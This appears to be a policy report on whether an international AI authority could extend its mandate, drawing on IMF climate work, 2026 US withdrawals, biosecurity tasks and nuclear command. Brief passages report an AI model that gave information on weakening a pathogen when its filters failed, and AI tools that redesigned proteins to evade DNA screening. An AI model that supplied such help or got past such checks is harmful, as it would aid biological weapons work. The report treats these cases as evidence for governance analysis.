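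The IMF's members approved the main steps. In 2021 the Executive Board, which represents them, endorsed a climate strategy and then a 6% budget increase over three years for five subjects, including gender and climate, which received 37% of the increase. These figures come from *The Fund's Approach to Climate-Related Issues*, part of a 2026 evaluation by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which is independent of the Fund's management. The Board paid for 70 new climate posts, fewer than the 95 the strategy had foreseen.

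The departments concerned then overspent their climate budgets by about 44% in each of the first two years, partly because more countries than expected wanted a new type of climate loan. So the Fund's climate work was mostly a lawful widening of its mandate, with some mandate creep.

American officials objected under both parties. In September 2023 Jay Shambaugh, a Treasury official in the Biden administration, argued that "the IMF should not be experts on climate issues". One of Liu's interviewees recalled similar American resistance when the Fund's leaders wanted to work on vaccines. In April 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Fund of mission creep and of spending "disproportionate time and resources" on climate, gender and social issues, according to Axios' *Bessent demands fixes at IMF and World Bank* (2025). But he also said the administration was eager to work with the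 Fund and the World Bank "so long as they can stay true to their missions", as quoted in Kitco's *US Treasury's Bessent urges IMF, World Bank refocus core missions* (2025).

Whether the effort was disproportionate depends on the measure. Climate work accounted for only 4.3% of the Fund's own spending at its peak, but almost 80% of the annual country reviews in 2022 discussed climate at some length. Staff told the evaluators that climate work had displaced other work only modestly and temporarily.

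The Fund changed its practice quickly. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Surveillance* found that fewer than half of the country reviews in 2025 discussed climate at length. The evaluators attributed the drop to lower interest in some capitals, weaker signals from the Fund's leaders, and instructions to cover such subjects more narrowly and less often. In *Spring Meetings 2025 wrap up* (2025), the Bretton Woods Project, a campaign group that monitors the Fund, accused the Fund's leaders of censoring themselves on climate and gender. There are no comparable figures for the Fund's work on gender.

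Yet the Board never reversed its decision. *The Chair's Summing Up* (IMF Independent Evaluation Office, 2026) records that when the Board discussed the evaluation on 27 May 2026, a few directors thought climate might have crowded out the Fund's core work, while most wanted sustained support for climate work. The United States has about a sixth of the votes, enough to block the largest decisions but far from a majority. It did not need to win a vote, because managers who depend on American goodwill, and on Congress to approve the country's share of the Fund's capital, cut the work back themselves. This fits Liu's finding that officials retreat when the leading member loses interest.

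The complaint was partly about the mandate and partly about which subjects the institutions took up. In October 2026 Bessent acknowledged that the Fund was "making progress at getting back to basics" but wanted it to do more about trade imbalances and exchange rates, "or risk being sidelined". That demand was consistent with a return to basics, because exchange rates are central to the Fund's original job. He was less consistent about the World Bank. According to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026), he condemned "years of mission creep" there while welcoming the Bank's plans for minerals, including deep-sea mining, and announcing American money for its nuclear energy fund.

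### The American withdrawals of 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN bodies. The only reason he gave for leaving any of them, in the memorandum *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), was that membership was "contrary to the interests of the United States".

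The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) complains of wasted money, ineffective work, "globalist agendas" and threats to American sovereignty. Secretary of State Rubio came closest to alleging overreach in *Withdrawal from Wasteful, Ineffective, or Harmful International Organizations* (2026), where he wrote that a "pragmatic framework" for cooperation had "morphed into a sprawling architecture of global governance". He also called the organisations redundant, badly run and captured by hostile interests.

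The list includes the UN's climate convention, its scientific panel on climate change and its International Law Commission. It also includes the International Cotton Advisory Committee and a forum of European highway research laboratories. For the UN entities, "withdrawal" means that the United States stops taking part in them or funding them, as far as the law allows, but it remains a member of the UN itself.

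The organisations left off the withdrawal list matter more for an AI authority. The IAEA and the OPCW are not on it, and nor is the ITU, which an American leads (The Record, *US announces withdrawal from dozens of international treaties*). The administration has therefore kept the US in the main bodies that inspect weapons-related materials and in one that writes technical standards. But Rubio said the review of other organisations was still under way, so the list may grow.

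Separately, the United States left the WHO on 22 January 2026. In September it gave notice that it would leave GRECO, a European group that monitors how well governments prevent corruption, which only Russia and Belarus had left before. *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift* (Lee, 2026) described the move as part of a retreat from bodies that the administration accuses of exceeding their mandates, being inefficient or not adapting to American policies.

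### When overreach is a pretext

The United States government did not give reasons for leaving each of the 66 organisations, so nobody can say how many it left because they had overreached. One way to judge a complaint is to ask whether it would disappear if the organisation went back to its original task.

By that test, overreach explains few of these departures. States created the climate convention to deal with climate change, and it still does that, so an administration that rejects "climate orthodoxy" is objecting to the purpose the convention was given. The cotton committee mostly collects statistics and advises governments on cotton, and can hardly have threatened American sovereignty. Rubio and Kennedy (2026), in *Termination of U.S. Membership in the World Health Organization (WHO)*, did allege that the WHO had "abandoned its core mission". But they mainly objected to its handling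 of COVID-19, and since fighting pandemics is the core mission, they were accusing it of doing its job badly.

The best example of a sincere American complaint about overreach concerns the International Monetary Fund. Officials from two opposing administrations made the complaint and asked for a specific change, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent softened his criticism when the Fund complied.

States also leave because other states do. Five countries announced within a year that they would quit the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences. One of them, Chad, cited a phone call in which an American official asked it to reconsider its membership, according to *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (Quell, 2026).

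In *Hello, goodbye* (2019), the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas examined 493 international organisations since 1945 and found about 200 such withdrawals, or roughly three a year. States were more likely to leave when their foreign policy preferences had moved away from those of the other members, and when an important member had already left. How democratic the country and the organisation were also mattered, but less. Nationalist governments were not the main explanation.

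Their data end before the recent American exits, which may not follow the same pattern. They also did not measure whether each organisation had widened its mandate, so the study cannot show what percentage of exits involved overreach. It does suggest that governments' wider disagreements usually matter more than any one decision by an organisation. A government that leaves during a quarrel over a new task may be doing so because of an older disagreement. Their later book, *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), argues that states often use withdrawal to bargain for changes, and that many come back.

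Criticism short of withdrawal does not always weaken an organisation. *Global Legitimacy Crises* (2022), by Thomas Sommerer, Hans Agné, Fariborz Zelli and Bart Bes, uses press reports to trace public attacks on 32 international organisations from 1985 to 2020. It studies legitimacy, the belief among states and the public that a body has the right to make its decisions, and identifies a crisis by an unusual surge in public challenges from governments, campaigners or citizens.

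Some of the organisations never had such a crisis. Of those that did, some lost money or found it harder to take decisions, but others became stronger, because a crisis can also mobilise supporters and push members into reform. The outcome depended partly on who attacked the organisation and how it was set up. Press reports are a better record of how loud a challenge is than of how many people have lost faith, and they might miss a quiet loss of confidence among finance ministers. Still, the AI authority's founders need not treat every protest as the start of a collapse. A complaint from a state that holds most of the computing power would be more serious.

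### What the AI authority could still inspect

The United Nations panel estimates that 75% of the computing power of the top 500 AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15% is in China. These figures give a rough idea of how serious a member's departure from the AI authority would be. Suppose that every country joins and that the authority may inspect all 500, which overstates its reach because it could not enter military facilities. If a member then leaves, the authority can no longer inspect that member's share of the computing power.

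| Who leaves | Computing power still covered | Largest remaining share of what is covered |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | United States, 75% |
| China | 85% | United States, 88% |
| United States | 25% | China, 60% |
| Both | 10% | Spread among other countries |

The third column shows why one exit might lead to another. After an American withdrawal, China would hold 15 of the remaining 25 percentage points, so inspectors would spend most of their time in China while its main rival went uninspected. The Chinese government would then have a strong reason to leave too, which would reduce coverage to 10%. A Chinese withdrawal would reduce coverage less, as the second column shows, but nearly all inspections would then fall on the United States. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's finding that one member's exit makes others more likely is especially relevant to an agreement between two competitors.

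The share of computing power that the authority covers could also shrink after one country left, even if no others followed. If American computing power doubled in the year after the United States left, while everyone else's grew by half, that share would fall from 25% to 20%, and to about 16% after a second such year. Companies might speed this up by moving their largest projects out of the authority's reach.

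These numbers measure hardware rather than danger, and a small data centre can still run a harmful model. An inspector in a member state might also learn something useful about an American company's foreign operations. But the authority's second task, testing the most capable models, would suffer at least as much, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all of them. The United States could reduce coverage just as much without formally withdrawing, by refusing visas.

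Losing either of its two largest members would weaken the AI authority more than losing any other country. The Whaling Commission, by comparison, could lose Japan and still protect whales in most of the ocean.

### One central AI body or several

The risk of losing legitimacy through overreach is relevant to whether one organisation should handle AI at all. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, examines that question using the history of trade, environmental and security agreements.

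The two main arguments for a central body are political weight and efficiency. A central body would have more weight than a collection of small ones, and so a better chance of influencing powerful states and companies. Governments would also pay for one secretariat and send diplomats to one set of meetings, which matters most to poor countries that cannot staff a dozen.

Against this, they argued that a central body is likely to be slow to create and hard to change, and could be out of date by the time it starts work. If it fails, there is nothing else to take over. Its founders also have to choose between wide membership and strict rules, because strict rules put states off joining and rules that everyone can accept tend to be weak.

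Some considerations could count for or against a central body. When several organisations deal with a subject, governments can "forum shop" by taking an issue to whichever one is most likely to give them the answer they want. A strong central body would discourage this, but forum shopping also lets states get round a body that one member has blocked. A central body could also coordinate policies better, although separate organisations sometimes divide up the work sensibly on their own.

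Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that being stuck with a bad one might be worse than having several bodies. They expected the existing patchwork of institutions to last and recommended watching whether it organised itself.

The coverage figures strengthen the point about brittleness. If the AI authority handled both data centres and a new subject, an American objection to the new subject could make it lose its oversight of the data centres too. Having two separate organisations would confine the dispute to the new subject. But it would also invite another American complaint, about "overlapping mandates" and "duplicative actions", in the words of a Rubio memo quoted in Fox News' *State Department declares international bureaucracies no longer get blank checks from US*. An optional protocol would partly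 avoid both problems. A state that dislikes the new task could decline it without leaving the organisation, and the same staff could do both jobs for the states that accept.

### Four tests for a credible extension

The cases suggest four conditions that a new task should meet before a body takes it on.

1. There is a lawful route to the new task, such as an amendment, a protocol or a power that the treaty already grants.
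2. The body has expertise it can use for the task, or can realistically hire it.
3. The states that hold what the body would check consent to the checking.
4. The task fills a gap that no existing body fills.

| Extension | Lawful route | Expertise | Consent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider nuclear inspections, 1997 | Yes | Yes | Yes, from states that joined | Yes |
| Ban on commercial whaling, 1982 | Probably | Yes, but members set it aside | No | Largely |
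| Controls on intrusion software, 2013 | Yes | Too little at first | Yes, then American delay | Yes |
| Climate work at the Monetary Fund, 2021 | Yes | Partly | From most members | Doubtful |

The first test is the easiest to pass, and all four extensions probably passed it. Extending a mandate lawfully protects a body in court and makes a charge of mandate creep harder to sustain, but Japan still left the Whaling Commission.

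Expertise is partly a matter of degree. Under its guidance, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) gives climate advice only where it has the relevant knowledge, and it hired 52 outside specialists. Many IMF staff still worried that ordinary macroeconomists lacked depth on the subject. Having the right people is also not enough if members or managers ignore them, as Hammond found.

Consent is the most important of the four for an inspectorate. It has to come from the states whose sites, models or materials the body wants to see, and even a large majority of other states cannot give it for them. For the AI authority's existing tasks, those states are mainly the United States and China. A new subject might require consent from different states. Consent also has to last, but a government may withdraw what its predecessor gave, as the Fund's experience with Washington suggests.

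Enthusiasts for a new task are most likely to skip the fourth test, which is whether other bodies already work in the field. If they do, a newcomer gives them reasons to resist it and gives its critics an easy argument about waste. The World Bank and the International Energy Agency were already working on parts of the climate problem when the Fund expanded. An empty field can be misleading too, because governments sometimes keep it empty on purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate, partly because the United States rejected one in 2001.

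## Could an AI authority extend to biosecurity?

The most obvious gap in biosecurity is the lack of any inspectorate for biological weapons, but there are others. The field also includes more ordinary work, such as checking who orders synthetic DNA, and a regulator could take on one part without the others. The AI authority could credibly test general-purpose models for dangerous biological capabilities, and probably the largest specialised biological models too. It would be poorly suited to screening DNA orders or overseeing laboratories, and it could not cover state weapons programmes because its mandate excludes military activities.

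The table lists five tasks in order, from most to least closely related to AI. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard study of American biosecurity, divides prevention work in a similar way.

| Task | What someone has to examine | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|
| Testing general-purpose models for dangerous biological skills | Chatbots and AI agents | Developers and a few national institutes |
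| Governing specialised biological models and their data | Models trained on genetic and protein data | Mostly the developers themselves |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Orders and customers | DNA companies, often voluntarily |
| Overseeing laboratories | Buildings, staff and stored pathogens | National regulators, with WHO guidance |
| Investigating state weapons programmes | Secret government work | No standing body |

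### How much AI raises the risk

Language models do very well on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% on the Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025), while expert virologists scored about 22% on questions in their own specialities. But a written test does not show whether a model can help a beginner do laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether AI models help novices do laboratory biology. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the Internet, and 76 to use the Internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Participants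 worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. People with models also got further through the tasks on average, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So if 10% of beginners would manage a task with the Internet alone, about 14% would manage it with a model, though the figure could plausibly be as low as 7%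 or as high as 26%. The models often gave wrong answers about genetic sequences and materials. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not let most beginners do complex virology within eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people in either group finished. The trial also doesn't show how much a model would help a trained biologist, or a team with money and time.

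Newer models are more capable, and their developers' assessments of them are less reassuring. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the company's threshold for helping with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached a higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

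There are also some signs of attempted misuse. *Trump-Xi Summit*, an article by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic documented, for the first time, misuse of its models that could support biological weapons development. Google reported one user who had tried to write a guide to developing such a weapon. These reports don't show how far the users would have got without a model.

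The UN's Scientific Panel thinks that AI is lowering the expertise people need, but that the size of the risk is still unclear. It calls this an "evidence dilemma" because governments need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough, so governments should agree in advance on clear triggers for action. Someone would then have to measure whether a model had reached a trigger.

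### Why the AI authority might do it, and why not

The best argument for extending the AI authority to biosecurity is that its staff would already have access to the most capable models, the equipment to test them, and records of what each one could do. A separate biological body would have to ask the same companies and governments for the same access. The authority could also compare models from different developers on one scale, whereas each company now sets its own thresholds. If a new model was unusually good at virology, the authority could warn DNA synthesis companies and health agencies before the developer released it.

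Some governments already see AI and biosecurity as connected. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued at the Security Council meeting in September 2026 that AI makes it easier to obtain knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that has both peaceful and harmful uses. France used this argument to justify discussing AI in the Council.

There are three main objections. The authority's staff would know about models and computers, but few would know how to judge a laboratory's ventilation or a vaccine plant's records. Other organisations would resent a newcomer, as UNESCO and the WHO resented each other over bioethics. The military exclusion would also be especially awkward in biology, because armed forces run many biodefence laboratories, where scientists study dangerous pathogens to protect soldiers from them.

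Lewis (2026) raises a more political objection in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*. He thinks calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons are "disconnected from reality". He argues that the nuclear agreements of the Cold War rested on a fear that leaders in Washington and Moscow shared after the Cuban missile crisis. He sees no such shared fear about AI, and suspects that China might negotiate mainly to slow American progress. He would also limit the talks to a few participants and keep them out of the UN.

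Lewis adds that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, since a disease may spread back to the attacker, and that AI does not change this. This difficulty is probably why most governments have not used them. But he goes too far in claiming that the only uses so far were in a salad bar and a subway car. Japan spread plague in Chinese cities during the Second World War, and anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001. The risk of infecting one's own side would also deter a government more than a group that wanted to kill as many people as possible.

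Lewis's political doubts apply to the AI authority as a whole, and if he is right, states will not create it. The other three objections get stronger as the work moves further from AI, so each task needs to be assessed separately against four tests: whether the authority has a lawful route to take it on, whether it has the expertise, whether states consent, and whether there is a gap to fill.

### Testing general-purpose models

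Developers do most of the biological testing of their own models. A few governments, including those of the United States and Britain, have institutes that also test models. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU formed a network to compare methods, but China was not among them.

A lawful route into biosecurity would be easy to find. If the treaty required the AI authority to certify that models are safe, the authority would probably have an implied power to test their biological skills. If the treaty covered only other skills, such as hacking, the members would need an amendment or a protocol. Naming biology in the original treaty would be simpler and would prevent later complaints of mandate creep.

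The authority would need to hire virologists to write the questions and grade the answers. It could not repeat a trial like Hong's for every model, because that trial took eight weeks and the researchers published it almost six months after the last session. The authority would therefore have to rely mostly on written tests, with an occasional laboratory trial to check whether high scores still overstate how much a model helps people.

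Consent would be harder, because the test records would be dangerous. American officials might worry about what Chinese staff would learn from an American model, and Chinese officials might worry about the reverse. Each country's own institute could run the test by an agreed method, while a few foreign inspectors confirm that it followed the method and see only a grade. The other side would have to accept the grade largely on trust, but it would learn more than it does now.

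Both governments have some reason to agree. They have already made a narrow deal on AI incidents, and neither gains if a terrorist uses the other's model to start an epidemic. But American consent is still uncertain because the White House is hostile to global governance of AI.

National institutes fill only part of the gap. According to the United Nations report, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and institutions for independent assessment are still "embryonic". The Kenyan and Indonesian governments, for example, have to rely mostly on what developers and a few foreign governments choose to publish.

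Biological testing is therefore a credible extension, as long as the United States and China can agree on who sees the results. The military exclusion would do little harm, because testers would examine the civilian version of a model, which has the same skill in virology when an army uses it. They would miss only models that developers built or retrained for the armed forces.

### Specialised biological models and their data

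Some models learn from genetic sequences or protein structures instead of ordinary text. Scientists use them to design medicines and enzymes, but the models could also help someone alter a pathogen. Lewis reports that in August 2026 American researchers used AI to design new viruses, which attack only bacteria. Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the working group on the Biological Weapons Convention, mentioned such research when he opened its session that month. According to CBW Events, he warned that the technology could outpace governments' ability to prevent its misuse.

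The developers of these models mostly decide for themselves what precautions to take. When the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, built its genetic model Evo 2 in 2025, it left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. But the *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, cited a survey that found safeguards in only 3% of 375 biological AI tools. The United States briefly required reports from developers that used more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train a model mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked the order behind this rule in January 2025.

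The AI authority's inspectors could find the largest biological models fairly easily. Training Evo 2 took roughly 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which would take about 3,200 advanced chips a week at the speed Scher and colleagues assumed. Computing on that scale happens in large data centres. But many useful biological models are hundreds of times smaller, and a university can train one on its own machines, in buildings the authority would have no right to enter.

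Testing biological models also requires different expertise. A tester can ask a chatbot questions, but a genetic model produces sequences, and finding out whether they work may take a laboratory experiment. For a dangerous pathogen, that experiment could breach the Biological Weapons Convention or appear to. The authority would have to test the model with harmless substitutes and estimate how well it would perform on dangerous pathogens.

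Controlling the data raises a different problem. Public databases in the United States, Europe and Japan share genetic sequences freely, and vaccine researchers depend on them. Governments are already arguing at the WHO about which databases should hold sequences from dangerous pathogens and on what terms. Developing countries want to benefit from the data they provide, while the AI authority would want to keep some of it from model developers. If the authority joined the argument, it would probably delay an agreement further and gain little.

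The authority's members could credibly extend its mandate to the few largest biological models through an optional protocol. Almost nobody oversees these models, and most belong to countries whose consent the authority already needs. The members should leave small models to national governments, and data to the health and science organisations that manage it.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

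Laboratories commonly buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Before shipping, a careful company compares the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks that the customer is legitimate. Buying DNA is one of the few steps at which someone with a harmful design on a computer needs an outsider's help to produce it.

Much of this screening is voluntary. Companies in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which began in 2009 and says its members have about 80% of the world's capacity, have promised to screen. Companies that skip the checks can charge less and deliver faster, so those that screen have asked governments for rules that bind everyone.

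Governments have responded slowly.

- **United States.** In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen their orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace this framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. In August 2026 the Russian technology site iXBT reported that the earlier checks still had no full replacement.
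- **European Union.** In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory as part of a Biotech Act, which needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member governments.
- **Britain.** The government published screening guidance in October 2024, which companies and their customers could follow voluntarily.

The United States seems to be taking biosecurity more seriously again. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that the administration is reviving work it had cut, because officials fear that AI could help people carry out biological attacks.

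An international organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), already works on screening. The Geneva non-profit grew out of an NTI project and opened in February 2024. It gives companies free screening software and helps write technical standards, but it cannot inspect companies or punish those that ignore the standards.

AI has already made screening harder. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in the journal *Science* that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. The team warned the software's makers before publishing, and the makers released updates that caught most of the redesigned versions. Makers of screening software therefore need to know what the newest models can do, and the AI authority would be well placed to tell them.

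That is a reason for the authority to share information with screeners, not to do the screening itself. Screening consists of comparing sequences and checking customers, and companies, IBBIS and the standards bodies know far more about both. The authority would also need a new protocol and consent from every country with a significant DNA company. The missing piece is legislation, which an AI regulator cannot pass for its members. Taking over screening would not be a credible extension of its mandate, but a duty to warn IBBIS and the companies about new models would be useful and could fit within its existing work on safety standards.

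### Laboratories and the Pandemic Agreement

A laboratory accident could start an epidemic even if it didn't involve AI. In 2023 the Global BioLabs project at King's College London counted 51 laboratories in operation at the highest level of containment, and many more at lower levels handle dangerous pathogens. National authorities license and inspect them, some much more strictly than others.

In 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups, and to secure the materials for making them. A committee of the Council, with a small group of experts, reviews governments' reports and matches governments that need help with those that offer it. The committee cannot inspect laboratories, and each country largely decides how well to guard its pathogens.

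The WHO publishes guidance on laboratory safety and security, but it rarely inspects laboratories. The main exception is for smallpox, which only two laboratories may keep, one in Atlanta and one near Novosibirsk in Siberia. WHO teams have visited each about every two years. The United States and Russia accept these inspections because they cover one virus at two known sites. The inspections in Atlanta may be harder to continue now that the United States has left the WHO.

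COVID-19 showed how little the WHO can do without such consent. In June 2025, its expert group on the origins of the virus reported that China had not supplied much of the information it requested, including material on laboratories in Wuhan. The group could neither confirm nor rule out an accident there.

The Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO's members adopted on 20 May 2025, will do little to change this. It is legally binding, but it deals mainly with preparing for pandemics and sharing vaccines, medicines and knowledge. The agreement also states that it gives the WHO's secretariat no authority to order changes to national laws. After the disputes over the WHO's emergency powers, governments evidently wanted to prevent the WHO's mandate from gradually expanding.

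States cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and in return would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

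Negotiators failed to finish the annex by May 2026, and the WHO's members gave them another year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, explains that African countries and the European Union then proposed rival systems. Both include a WHO-coordinated network of laboratories and binding contracts with users of the material. They differ over where to keep samples and data, who may pass them on, and when a company starts to owe something in return. Another dispute is whether to write standard contracts into the annex or let the WHO negotiate with each manufacturer.

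In September, negotiators still disagreed about what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). WHO members now aim to adopt the annex to the pandemic agreement in May 2027.

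The AI authority would have little to offer in biosecurity. Its inspectors would know how to examine a data centre, but inspecting a high-containment laboratory requires people who understand air handling, waste treatment and staff health records. A new protocol could lawfully extend the authority's mandate, but every country with such laboratories would have to consent, and many have refused much milder requests from the WHO. Governments have deliberately left this gap in international inspection.

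AI software may still become useful in laboratories. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, has examined how such software could help monitor laboratory activity and classify goods for export control. The authority could write standards for it if national regulators asked for them, but extending the authority's mandate to laboratory oversight itself would not be credible.

### Investigating state weapons programmes

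No organisation routinely checks whether governments are developing biological weapons. The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged *use* of chemical or biological weapons at the request of any UN member, under a mechanism that the General Assembly set up in 1987 and the Security Council endorsed a year later. The mechanism has no standing inspectors and relies on a list of experts and laboratories that governments nominate. Investigators used it in Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992 and in Syria in 2013, each time over chemical weapons. It does not cover secret weapons development, and investigators need permission to enter the country.

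The Australia Group tries to make weapons programmes harder to supply. It began in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, and now includes 42 countries and the EU, but not China or Russia. Its members agree by consensus on lists of chemicals, pathogens and equipment that need an export licence, though these decisions are not legally binding. Several developing countries regard the licences as a way of denying them technology, and this dispute is one of the main obstacles in the talks on the Biological Weapons Convention. An AI authority that adopted the Australia Group's lists would be siding with its members in that dispute.

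Inspectors who look for a weapons programme also have to judge intentions. NTI points out that biological tools have so many legitimate uses that an observer can infer almost nothing about someone's purpose from seeing them use one. To assess the incidents it found, Anthropic considered which pathogens were involved, how established the user's institution was, and whether the user had hidden their identity or location. In one case, its model gave a user information because the work was explicitly about weakening a pathogen, and its filters did not block the answer. An inspector who sees only fermenters and freezers would know less than a company that can read the whole conversation, and even the company may be unsure.

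Mistakes about suspected weapons sites can be serious. Lewis recalls that the United States bombed a medicine factory in Sudan in 1998 on the evidence of satellite images and soil samples. He says the suspicion was of biological weapons, but American officials had alleged that the factory was making an ingredient for nerve gas. The example still supports his point that such suspicions are hard to verify from a distance, without the consent of the country concerned.

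The AI authority would fail at least three of the four tests. Its treaty would forbid it to examine military work, so the members would have to remove the exclusion that had persuaded some of them to join. Its staff would lack the necessary experience in microbiology and intelligence. The governments most worth investigating would almost certainly refuse consent. The gap is undeniable, but governments that want to fill it would do better to strengthen the Secretary-General's mechanism, which already has a mandate and a list of experts. CBW Events mentions the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, as another possible forum if the current talks fail.

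### Trump's promise of an AI verification system

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised diplomats because the United States had resisted verification since rejecting the convention's draft protocol in 2001.

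The White House published no plan. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders, notes that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject. The United States submitted no working paper on the idea when the Convention's working group met that December, although the group was discussing verification.

American officials instead held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), lists "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their voluntary reports, flag worrying research, detect outbreaks early and improve the screening of DNA orders. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph, where he called for "new thinking" but did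 not connect verification with AI. Zanders adds that the speakers avoided questions about how to make an AI system reliable enough for the job.

The pledge had produced little by late 2026. When the working group met again in August, Iran was the only government that had submitted a paper by the opening day, and that paper was about attacks on medical and biological facilities.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that diplomats had focused too much on the idea's technical weakness and missed its political value, since an American president had publicly supported enforcing the Convention. It accepted that no expert expects AI alone to solve the verification problem. Zanders is more dismissive, and the lack of any proposal in the following year supports his view. Still, a later negotiator could cite the president's pledge in talks with the United States.

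The most practical use for AI would be to analyse information that governments already provide. According to an article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, AI could process this data faster than human analysts, within the Convention's existing procedures. For example, software might detect that a country's scientists had published work from a laboratory missing from its annual report. But this check would not work for the many members that send no report.

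The hardest part of Trump's promise to keep is that everyone should trust the system. Russia and China would be unlikely to accept accusations from software built by an American company, and the United States would not accept a Chinese system either. The AI authority could help without becoming a weapons inspectorate. If the Convention's members asked, it could test a proposed system for errors, bias and tampering, and publish the results. Its staff would need to understand AI models, as their job already requires, but they would not have to enter a laboratory or decide whether any country had broken the ban.

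## Could an AI authority extend to nuclear command?

A system for checking biological research could use information that governments already share, but they guard details of nuclear command far more closely, because a rival that understands a country's command system may learn how to disable it. The AI authority therefore could not realistically inspect such systems. It could credibly write test standards for AI products that armed forces buy, keep a public record of promises that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and give governments facts about civilian AI models during a crisis.

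### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Nuclear command begins with early warning. Satellites detect the heat of missile launches, and radars then track the missiles. AI could sort these signals faster and combine more of them, but it could also make mistakes. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that a real attack would begin with so few and reported the warning as a false alarm.

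Even when a warning system is very reliable, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose a system detects 99.9% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years, and that the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million. In a billion days, the system would give about 999 true alarms and 10,000 false ones, so roughly 91% of its alarms would be false. Yet an officer who had never seen it make a mistake would be inclined to believe it. Engineers also have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train an AI system on, so they have to rely on simulations.

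AI could also analyse intelligence, for example by searching satellite images for mobile missile launchers. An accurate system could be as dangerous as a faulty one, because a government that thinks its rival can find and destroy its missiles has a reason to launch them early in a crisis.

A third use is advising leaders. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a president might have ten minutes or less to respond. A program that summarised the attack and ranked possible responses would influence the decision even if a person made it. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would help with such decisions but must never make them.

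In communications, AI could route orders around damaged links and detect intruders. A mistake there might delay a genuine order or let a false one through.

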